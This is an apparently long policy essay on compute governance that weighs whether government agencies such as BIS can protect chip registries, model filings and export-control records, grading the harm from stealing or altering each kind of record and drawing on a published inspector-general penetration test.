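# Government Cybersecurity Capacity and the Workability of Compute Governance

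## Compute governance and the worry about government computer security

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means processing power, which for the largest AI models comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Under compute governance, a government monitors or restricts who has those chips and what they use them for. To do this, it has to know where the chips are, who owns them, what models the owners are training and sometimes how the owners protect those models. Companies prefer to keep much of this information private, and some of it would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. Intruders have stolen the contents of large government databases before, so it is reasonable to ask whether a government should gather such information at all.

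### Why regulators look to chips

Developing AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Datasets, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because anyone can copy them easily. Compute relies on chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make it easier to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, so a seller or a government can deny someone access to them. Computing power is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

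AI chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. New chips therefore enter the market from a handful of places, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve this concentration for this reason. There are also relatively few chips to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A registry of AI chips would not need to include the chips in phones and laptops.

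Compute governance also has limits unrelated to security. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Sastry and colleagues accept both points and recommend compute governance mainly for the largest general-purpose models.

### Four kinds of regime

Chip tracking means keeping a registry of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are, and checking that it is accurate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the restriction. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors can check the registry by visiting data centres and counting the chips. A cheaper option is location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place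 its owner declared. In one version, the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, which times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks, was a candidate for the annual US defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

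A model registry is an official record of powerful AI models, their developers and the facts that developers must report about them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file an entry before they release a model and revisit it twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, a general description of its architecture and hardware, its test results, and the security standards that protect it. The paper recommends a minimal, confidential registry that governments oversee directly, with little outsourcing.

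Audit access is the right of a regulator or outside auditor to examine a developer's models, records or premises. Without it, a regulator mostly has to take the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures reported by companies, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to let agencies examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

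Treaty verification is how states check that other parties are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on training very large models. Such agreements are still proposals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a registry helps because few chips are left for a secret project if inspectors can account for nearly all of them and confirm that they are being used for permitted work. Other tools in the proposals include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and rerunning a developer's declared computations to see whether the results match. A treaty also creates a problem that domestic rules do not, because the people who receive the data may work for a rival state.

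### Villasenor's objection to the 2023 order

The best-known statement of the security worry responds to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. Developers had to describe their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to describe the physical and computer security protecting the training process and the weights. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

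Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the order applied these thresholds:

| What the owner or developer has | Reporting threshold |
| --- | --- |
| An AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | 10^20 operations per second at theoretical maximum, with network links over 100 gigabits per second |

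An operation here is one basic step of arithmetic. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At the 30 percent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume for real training, it would take about 39 days. Such a cluster would contain about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on their figure for the chip's peak speed. Few organisations owned a cluster near that size at the time.

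About three weeks after the order, John Villasenor warned in Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) that attackers could use the data in two ways. A database describing how companies protect their models would give a thief a "roadmap" for stealing them. A list of the country's largest clusters, with their locations and computing power, would give a hostile state a "target list" for a cyberattack meant to disable American computing. A state that wanted to be able to launch such an attack would try to steal the list well in advance.

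Villasenor cited past breaches to answer the expected objection that a government will protect data it knows is valuable. Intruders took records on tens of millions of people from the federal Office of Personnel Management in the mid-2010s, and in November 2023 the state of Maine disclosed a breach affecting about 1.3 million. He did not blame the staff, who he said work with old technology, small budgets and third-party tools of doubtful security. He also distinguished data a government must have, such as tax returns, from data about privately owned computers and models, for which he saw no inherent need.

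He advised the Commerce Department to write the rules on the assumption that foreign states will steal companies' reports from the government's systems, and said companies should therefore report only highly generalised information. This position is more moderate than the one the objection seems to lead to, because it allows a reporting regime as long as the reports are vague enough that losing them does little damage.

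Villasenor compares a developer to a jewellery store that stays safe because thieves have to guess at its defences, and concludes that mandatory reporting in itself undermines those defences. But that conclusion assumes a breach, since reporting to a regulator does not by itself inform thieves. The list of targets is also partly public already. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large and visible sites, but an attacker would probably target those first. No comparable public source describes how the leading developers protect their weights, so Villasenor's fear that a breach would give attackers a roadmap to those protections is more serious than his fear that it would give them a list of targets.

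Supporters of compute governance accepted the basic concern. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of strategic and commercial information among the risks of their own proposals, and they recommend collecting less information, using secure channels and limiting who can see the answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on chips, shared the concern. When it proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024, it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it (Federal Register, 2024). Under the same proposal, companies would email their quarterly notices to BIS, then submit detailed answers in a form that BIS would prescribe later. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

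President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), which removed the mandate for the proposed rule. By then BIS had already collected one round of answers through a mandatory survey that it sent to developers in January 2024. The Congressional Research Service raises the same worry about government computer security in the voluntary reviews of 2026, which could attract attackers by concentrating sensitive details of models in federal systems.

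### Four claims to test

Villasenor's argument runs several propositions together, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about different ones. Taken apart, the worry makes four claims about a regime:

1. The regime needs sensitive data.
2. A government would hold the data.
3. That government cannot protect the data.
4. Losing the data would defeat the regime, or cost more than the regime gains.

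The worry rules out a regime only if all four claims are true of it, so a designer can answer the worry by making any one of them false. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). A person can therefore find every claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

How much sensitive data compute governance needs depends on its design. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove what software it runs while hiding the data inside. A developer could use it to show that a training run stayed within a limit while revealing little else. Sastry and colleagues imagine a system that reveals only a single bit, whether the developer complied. But CNAS adds that regulators would still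 need a way to track who owns the chips, and some inspections to catch tampering, so data on chip ownership looks hard to avoid.

The government does not have to store the data itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, says that under the bill companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if there were credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Intruders could still target the companies, so this arrangement is an improvement only if the companies have better security than the government.

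Two breaches prove that governments sometimes lose large databases, but they don't establish how often this happens or that governments cannot protect the information they collect. Those breaches involved records on huge numbers of people, whereas filings from 15 companies could be stored on a few isolated machines. The security of those filings depends on the custodian's cybersecurity capacity, which is its ability to prevent, detect, contain and recover from intrusions, including the necessary staff, money, tools and procedures.

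The claim about consequences covers two kinds of failure, and each needs its own evidence. A theft can stop the regime from working, for example because smugglers now know which sites inspectors watch or because companies refuse to report. A theft can also leave the regime working but do more harm than the regime does good, if a rival state uses the stolen files to copy a leading model.

### What there is to protect

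Theft is only one risk to a chip registry, which can fail to keep its data secret, correct or usable. Security specialists call these three properties confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality fails when an intruder copies the registry and learns that a certain building holds 50,000 chips. Integrity fails when a smuggler's accomplice edits the entry for 2,000 chips so that they appear to be in a warehouse in Malaysia after they have left for China. Availability fails when criminals encrypt the registry and demand a ransom, and export officers can't look up any serial numbers for three weeks.

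Villasenor's commentary is entirely about confidentiality, as is most of the debate, but integrity may matter more to the regime itself. The regulator can still use a registry to locate chips after someone steals a copy, but a falsified registry makes a smuggler appear compliant. The remedies also differ, since backups can restore a locked registry and independent copies can expose an altered one, but nobody can make a stolen list secret again. "Breach" covers all of these cases because it means any unauthorised access to a system, whether or not the intruder takes data.

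### Weak security and weak enforcement

Critics of BIS often make a different complaint, that it cannot stop chip smuggling, and there is good evidence for this. Tavenner reports that the existing system is struggling to enforce the controls, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an agency with so few resources that a crackdown on smuggling has proved almost impossible. But weak enforcement is not direct evidence that a government cannot protect the data from intruders, because an agency with too few export officers may still have well-defended servers.

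Weak security and weak enforcement are related. A shortage of money can cause both, and an intruder who falsifies a registry undermines the enforcement that relies on it. Strengthening enforcement can also make a breach more damaging, because the usual remedy is to collect more information, such as regular location checks on every exported chip, and that gives an intruder more data to steal.

Judging a particular proposal starts with identifying what data the regime would have to collect and how much harm the theft of each item would do, because an agency's weak security matters little if it holds nothing worth stealing. An assessor can then estimate the chance of a breach over the regime's lifetime from the security of the agencies that would hold the data and from past breaches of comparable government databases. The next question is whether such a breach would end the regime or only hurt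 it. The answers determine how to design chip tracking, audits, model registries and treaty checks so that a breach does less damage, and which governments may receive the data and on what conditions.

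## Listing the data each regime needs and grading the harm of its theft

Two American measures show in some detail what a government would record about AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted. The remote-access rule, which BIS issued in November 2026, covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Proposals for model registries and treaties are mostly less specific, so chips are the best place to start an inventory.

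### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, the Act was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the committee's.

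The committee text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The department can choose among several kinds, each of which creates different records. An on-site inspection produces a count of the chips at one address on one day, and a company attestation is a signed statement that the company can account for its chips. Location pings produce a continuing log. If two million chips each responded once a day, the log would grow by 730 million entries a year.

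*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) describes two other provisions in the committee text that determine what data BIS itself would hold. One requires a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. An earlier draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga 2025), called for a report only when a licence holder had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the newer wording, a mechanism that stays broken is enough to require a report, so BIS would probably receive more reports, many of them about innocent owners.

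The other provision allows the department to maintain a register showing where each exported AI chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it would help with both current enforcement and a future treaty. Since it is optional, the department will decide after the Act passes whether BIS holds a complete registry or only a file of exceptions, and the harm from theft would be very different in each case. The 2025 draft includes a bracketed query, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", beside a power to demand information from licence holders, which suggests the drafters were also unsure.

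Some of this data will exist whatever Congress does. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that specialist AI cloud companies in other countries would have to install its Fleet Intelligence program, which can trace chips during audits by American officials.

### The remote-access rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not import by using a data centre in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud.

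The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows the gap. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US-based companies are exempt from that second requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

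Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The cluster threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was about 100,000 H100s. The two rules cover different things, but BIS will now keep records on far smaller installations than that order would have reached.

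The rule also creates records of who uses the chips remotely, which a chip registry lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. The companies can keep most of what they find to themselves until they apply for a licence. The government's file is then likely to link a named customer to a named data centre and an amount of computing power.

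### The test of added harm

A stolen record does harm only so far as it lets the thief do something that was impossible or harder before. Many arguments about registries skip this and treat any sensitive-sounding fact as equally dangerous to lose. The added harm from one record, for one kind of attack, is

added harm = (p₁ − p₀) × L

where p₁ is the chance that the attack succeeds if the thief has the record, p₀ is the chance if the thief has only what is available elsewhere, and L is the loss from a successful attack.

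Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack on a large data centre would cost $1 billion, and that an attacker who has found the building from public sources has a 2 percent chance of success. Stealing an official record of the address might raise that chance to 2.1 percent by removing some doubt, which adds $1 million of expected harm. Stealing a description of which doors and networks lack monitoring might raise it to 5 percent, which adds $30 million, even though the building and the possible loss are the same.

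The formula leaves out how long the advantage lasts. A company can change a password within an hour and fix a software flaw within days or months, but it can't move a data centre or take back a copied model. A record should get a lower grade if the victim can make it worthless, provided the victim discovers the theft.

The grades in the inventory below are judgements. "Low" means that a thief could learn most of the record elsewhere or do little with it. "Moderate" means that the thief would gain a real commercial, criminal or diplomatic advantage. "High" means that the record would help someone defeat a defence or escape an investigation. "Severe" means that the theft alone would give the thief what the regime exists to control.

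| Record | What would create it | What a thief gains beyond other sources | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip serial numbers | Chip registry | Valid numbers for forged papers, and a way to join stolen files together | Low |
| Owners and end-users | Chip registry, export licences | Names of smaller buyers | Moderate |
| Sites and chip counts | Chip registry, inspections | Exact counts, and sites too small to notice | Low for the largest known sites, moderate for others |
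| Location checks | Pings to trusted servers | Which chips have stopped answering | Moderate |
| Diversion and tampering reports | Chip Security Act | Warning to suspects, and tricks that have worked | High |
| Cloud customers | Remote-access rule | Who rents computing power, where and how much | Moderate |
| Model facts | Model registry | Size, training compute and general design before release | Moderate, falling after release |
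| Security descriptions | Model registry, audits | Where the defences are and where they are missing | High |
| Test results | Model registry, audits | Little from scores, much from working methods of misuse | Moderate to high |
| Treaty declarations | Treaty verification | Military or unannounced sites | Moderate to high |
| Model weights | Only an audit that copies them | The model itself | Severe |

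Some of these grades depend on who the thief is. If a treaty entitles a rival state to see the declarations, only theft by someone else adds harm. Cloud customers' names would interest a competitor's sales staff and also a government that wanted to know which of its companies relied on American chips. Serial numbers are useless to almost everyone until a thief has two files that share them, such as a BIS registry and a freight company's shipping papers. Together, those files could show how a particular owner's stock had grown month by month. An assessor should therefore grade the combination of records that one intrusion would yield, as well as each record separately.

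The imprecision of location checks weakens enforcement, but it can also limit the harm of a theft. A timed signal may prove only that a chip is within 1,500 kilometres of a server, which is little help to an inspector and would not let a thief who copied the log find the building. The pattern of failures is more revealing, because a run of missed checks may point to chips that someone has moved.

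The owners' names can be hard to find elsewhere. On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government was struggling to enforce the new American rules because it lacked proper records of the country's chip customers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names. A foreign intelligence service may know more than the Malaysian trade ministry, but if the host government can't compile the list, a smuggler looking for a seller probably can't either, and a stolen copy would save a good deal of searching.

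### How much of the target list is already public

Villasenor's fear of a "target list" is about sites, and a large data centre is hard to hide. It needs building permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can see, and its owner has reasons to announce it to investors and local officials. Even so, Epoch AI's search of public evidence located only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. How much a stolen registry would add to public knowledge depends on what kind of buildings house the rest.

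Suppose a country's registry lists 2 million AI chips at 400 sites, distributed as follows. All the figures are illustrative, and the power column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power.

| Number of sites | Chips at each site | Chips in total | Power per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 90 | 8,000 | 720,000 | 11 megawatts |
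| 300 | About 930 | 280,000 | 1.3 megawatts |

A site in the top row is an industrial project that a town would know about. A site in the bottom row could be a few rows of server cabinets in a shared building, and nobody could tell them from a bank's cabinets using satellite images.

If public sources reveal all ten of the largest sites, a state that wants to disable the country's computing power already knows where half of it is. The registry would add 390 sites, but few would be worth attacking, because destroying a middle-sized site would remove 0.4 percent of the country's chips and destroying a small one about 0.05 percent. On these assumptions, the concern that a stolen registry would serve as a target list is weak.

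Stealing the registry would help an attacker considerably more if public sources reveal only 15 percent of the chips, the share in Epoch AI's count. The attacker would then already know three of the ten largest sites and would learn the other seven, which hold 35 percent of the country's chips, from the registry. It is uncertain which case is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's figure is better read as a minimum, because one research organisation compiled it from open sources, while a hostile state has its own satellites and agents and can search for years. A state that plans for war would probably find most 140-megawatt sites without the registry. It might miss a large installation inside an older building, or one whose owner had used a subsidiary's name on the permits.

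Villasenor was also writing mainly about cyberattacks, where a street address is of little use. A remote intruder needs network addresses, software versions and the names of staff with privileged accounts. A chip registry doesn't need any of these, and if it leaves them out, an intruder who steals a copy learns which companies matter most but not how to get into their systems.

The small sites in the invented registry barely matter to a hostile state, but they are where an ordinary thief would learn the most from the list. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, a small site holds about $28 million of hardware, perhaps in a shared building with ordinary guards. A criminal gang gains nothing from the address of a famous campus with its own security force, but it might gain a lot from the addresses of 300 places that nobody has written about.

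### Why defences, flaws and suspects rank higher

A description of a company's defences can reduce an attacker's work at every site the company runs, and attackers can rarely find the same information in public. How much it helps them depends heavily on its detail. An attacker would learn little from a statement that a developer meets a named security standard, because a competent attacker would already assume roughly that. But a network diagram, a list of who can reach the weights, or a note that the night shift doesn't watch a certain alarm would save weeks of risky exploration.

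One objection rests on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer whose safety depends on hiding its arrangements was never safe. The principle is good advice for designers, but it fits companies less well than ciphers, because a working company has old servers, temporary exceptions and contractors with too much access, and an honest security description will mention some of them. The objection does justify a lower grade for descriptions that cover only the intended design.

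Unpatched flaws are even more dangerous until they are fixed. An auditor's report may list ten weaknesses that the developer has three months to repair, and during those months a thief who has the report doesn't need to find them. A flaw in the chips themselves would have a wider effect. If one software fault let an owner fake a location check, it might work on every chip of that type, which could mean hundreds of thousands of chips in the invented registry, whereas a stolen address exposes only one building.

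Chip tracking could produce this kind of document. Huizenga's 2025 draft would have Commerce assess how susceptible each security mechanism is to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale. Commerce would need that analysis to choose well among the mechanisms, but a smuggling network would find it about as useful because it would show the cost of evading the checks. The draft requires an unclassified report to Congress but allows a classified annex, where the details of working attacks would belong. The 2026 committee text still calls for an assessment, due two years after enactment.

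Lists of suspected smugglers rank high for another reason. They are useful to the government only while the suspects are unaware of them. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, describes American authorities secretly placing tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation. Anyone who stole the list of those shipments could remove the trackers or send them to an innocent address. Public sources contain nothing comparable, so almost all of the list's value to a thief counts as harm added by the theft.

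A smuggler may learn even more from what is missing from the file. Suppose that broken software or network faults cause half a percent of the chips in the hypothetical registry to fail their checks in a given month. The government would then have reports on 10,000 chips, most of them belonging to honest owners. A smuggler who read the file would see which of his shipments had drawn attention and which routes were still safe. A leak would also harm the honest owners, who could look like smugglers before any official had examined their cases.

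The harm from stolen test results also varies. A thief would learn little from a model's high score on a test of hacking skill, and the developer may publish the score anyway. A full record of the test is more sensitive because it might contain the instructions that got the model past its safeguards, and those would still work until the developer fixed the problem. This risk is more pressing for the voluntary reviews under the 2026 executive order because they take place early, when the testers may be the only people who know about some of a model's weaknesses.

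### Model weights

Stolen model weights are useful in themselves, while every other record in the inventory helps a thief take some further step. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and can run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the copy.

No regime has to store weights on government computers. Even President Biden's order required only information about them. A reviewer can test a model by sending it questions while it runs on the developer's machines. An agency that takes its own copy for convenience goes from holding moderately sensitive filings to being one of the most valuable targets in the country.

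Weights are harder to steal than a registry in one respect, because they are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about two and a quarter hours. The hypothetical registry, at 500 bytes per chip, takes up one gigabyte and could be copied over the same line in eight seconds. A custodian can slow a theft of weights, and perhaps notice it, by limiting how much data may leave the building, but no practical limit would protect the registry.

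### Why a smuggler would sooner alter a record than read it

The grades so far cover only theft, and they change if an intruder can also edit the data. A smuggler already knows where his own chips are, so he learns little from reading their entries except whether an official has flagged them. If he can change those entries, he can make the government's records show that he is complying with the rules.

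Suppose a dealer has sold 2,000 chips, worth $60 million at $30,000 each, from one of the 400 invented sites to a buyer in China. Inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year, so they have a 5 percent chance each year of visiting this one and finding the chips missing, and about a 14 percent chance over three years. If an accomplice changes the chips' status to "destroyed", the count at the site will match the registry, and an inspector will find nothing wrong. The edit affects only 0.1 percent of the registry's entries, so it could easily be lost among ordinary clerical errors.

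The same fields therefore need two grades, one for reading and one for altering. For the invented registry they might be:

| Field | Harm if an intruder reads it | Harm if an intruder alters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | Low | High: a smuggled chip takes the identity of an honest one |
| Chip type | Low | Moderate: a restricted chip passes as an unrestricted one |
| Owner | Moderate | High: a sale to a barred buyer disappears |
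| Site | Low for the largest known sites, moderate for others | High: inspectors go to the wrong building |
| Last location check | Moderate | High: a missing chip seems to have answered |
| Status (in use, retired or destroyed) | Low | High: nobody looks for the chip again |
| Investigation flag | High | High: a case vanishes, or false cases multiply |

False cases could do as much damage as missing ones. An intruder who flagged legitimate chips at 50 sites would create two and a half years of work for inspectors who can make 20 visits a year, and smugglers could operate in the meantime.

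Inspection dates also belong in the high grade if the regime keeps them secret. Rehman notes that the committee text refers to "periodic" audits, and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Advance notice would also let an owner borrow chips for the day to fill an empty rack. Random visits catch more than visits on a fixed timetable, which smugglers would already know, but they also create a schedule that the agency has to protect.

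Tampering should not be the only concern, because altering a registry is usually harder than copying it. An old backup or a junior employee's account may be enough to read the data but not to change them. To go undetected, a false entry must also match the manufacturer's sales records, the export licence and the log of location checks, which other people hold. Tampering is therefore less likely than copying if somebody regularly compares the registry with those sources, but if nobody does, a single corrupt clerk could be enough to falsify it.

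## Checking the security of the agencies that would hold the data

Most of the American records in that inventory would go to BIS, and there is unusually direct evidence of how well BIS would protect them. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (Commerce OIG), evaluated BIS by having OIG staff act as intruders on the bureau's networks. The best evidence for the European Commission comes from two real breaches in 2026 and an older review by the EU's auditors. The best evidence for the British government comes from a set of independent checks on important computer systems.

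### The simulated attack on BIS

Commerce OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack, an authorised test in which auditors act as intruders to see whether an agency notices and stops them. The auditors started with access to the network, as if an outsider had already got in or an employee had turned disloyal. They followed a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use and tried 11 types of activity, such as stealing passwords, moving between networks and copying data out. The report calls the three networks A, B and C because BIS keeps sensitive information on them.

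| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software to detect intruders | None on the machines reviewed | Installed | Installed |
| When BIS noticed the attack | Never | After about nine days | After about nine days |
| Did fictitious records leave? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notable weakness | Could reach B and C | Held the most sensitive data, including licence applications | Held login details for a classified system |

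The nine days are better read as a minimum. BIS noticed the attack on Networks B and C only because the auditors, still undetected, deliberately did something they expected to set off an alarm, which a careful spy would not have done. On Network A, the auditors' attempts to trigger an alarm failed.

Network A's machines had no detection software because of a clerical mistake. The network's security plan required the software, but when BIS managers last checked the plan in 2022, it said the department supplied it. The list of shared controls, however, put the software out of scope, so each side's paperwork made the other responsible for it.

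When an alert did appear, BIS staff reacted, sometimes quickly, but they did not get the auditors out. They disabled administrator accounts, but the auditors' hidden connections stayed open. They blocked one internet address on Network B but not on Networks A and C. When they finally locked the auditors out of their accounts, the auditors telephoned the BIS helpdesk, which, without checking who they were, gave them an administrator password that many BIS machines shared.

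The auditors extracted more than 100,000 fake records, including Social Security and passport numbers. BIS had no tool to detect or block sensitive data leaving its systems, and its staff discovered the theft four days later, while reviewing the incident.

The auditors also guessed the passwords of 847 of the 6,638 accounts on the three networks, or 13 percent. BIS employees normally log in with a smart card or a token, which is strong protection, but each account's initial password still worked after the employee received one. In 814 of the 847 cases, the guessed password was a default that the helpdesk had given to everyone. If the helpdesk had issued random initial passwords, the auditors would have guessed the passwords of 33 accounts, or half a percent.

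Twenty files contained about 120 sets of login details that anyone with access could read. Three employees had saved login details for a classified system on the unclassified Network C, though one had saved only part of them. Those accounts were inactive or had expired passwords, and the department judged the risk low.

The most important finding for compute governance is that the application BIS uses to process export licences, which runs on Network B, cannot restrict which files a user opens. Users are supposed to see only the cases assigned to them, but the user whom the auditors observed could open another office's files. BIS managers confirmed this limitation and said that some investigations need broad access. An intruder with one working account could therefore read every sensitive file in the system.

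### What this means for chip records

The remote-access rule will probably add more data to that application, because each licence it requires will likely give BIS a file on a data centre's Chinese customers. Unless BIS has changed the application since the test, one stolen account could expose all of those files. BIS also collected AI developers' answers to its 2024 survey. If it stored them on one of the three networks, they were protected by the defences that the auditors got past.

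Because the auditors started inside, their test measured only the chance that an intruder would escape notice, not the chance of getting in. The chance of an unnoticed theft is the product of the two. A July 2023 breach provides some evidence about the chance of getting in. Hackers based in China accessed Commerce email accounts, including the Secretary's and some at BIS. Fourteen months later, BIS proposed the reporting rule under which AI developers would email it their quarterly notices. Even without the detailed answers, the inbox would have accumulated a list of companies planning very large training runs.

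Faster detection would help less with a chip registry than with most targets. An intruder could copy the hypothetical registry in eight seconds, so a security team would lose the file whether it caught him within an hour or after nine days. Quick detection would only limit what he does next, such as collecting each day's new location checks, reading diversion reports as they arrive or changing entries. To prevent the first copy, a custodian needs controls that work before anyone notices the intruder, mainly limits on what one account can open and barriers between networks, and BIS had serious faults in both.

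The test is weaker evidence about tampering than about copying. The auditors made unauthorised changes to BIS computers, but the published findings about the licensing application describe them reading files, not altering licence records. Falsifying an entry may or may not have been harder for a smuggler than copying one. An assessor who cares about the integrity of the records should ask for a test in which the auditors try to change one and see whether anyone notices.

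### Repairs since the test

BIS accepted all 13 recommendations and told the auditors that it had begun correcting the network settings they had exploited. FedScoop reports that in a letter dated May 15, 2025, before the evaluation was published, BIS said it had already taken steps to scan for exposed login details and generate strong passwords.

Nevertheless, Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed all 13 recommendations as unimplemented on March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the evaluation came out. The same list includes other Commerce security reviews with work outstanding:

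| Subject of the review | Date | Recommendations | Unimplemented on March 31, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing flaws in the most valuable systems | September 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| Stronger logins for the most valuable systems | January 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| The department's security monitoring programme | December 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| Weather service operational technology | February 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| BIS detection and response | June 2025 | 13 | 13 |
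| Handling flaws that the public reports | November 2025 | 3 | 2 |

Commerce bureaus seem to finish most security repairs, but it takes them about two years. BIS had less time than most of the others, though one recommendation from the November 2025 review was complete after four months. The list omits reviews with no outstanding recommendations, so a fuller comparison would make BIS look worse.

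BIS may have done some of the work even though the completed column shows zero, because a recommendation can stay open when most of the work on it is done. The BIS evaluation is absent from a separate list of reports with unresolved recommendations. Recommendations are usually unresolved because an action plan is missing or under review, so BIS probably has an agreed plan that it has not completed.

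BIS's history is a reason not to give it credit for the repairs it says it has made. In 2009, auditors found that BIS had no inventory of the hardware and software in its main export-control system. BIS drew up plans to correct this and other faults, and marked the plans closed in 2011. Commerce OIG's *Lack of Basic Security Practices Hindered BIS' Continuous Monitoring Program* (2015) found the same types of fault in the same system, including the missing inventory.

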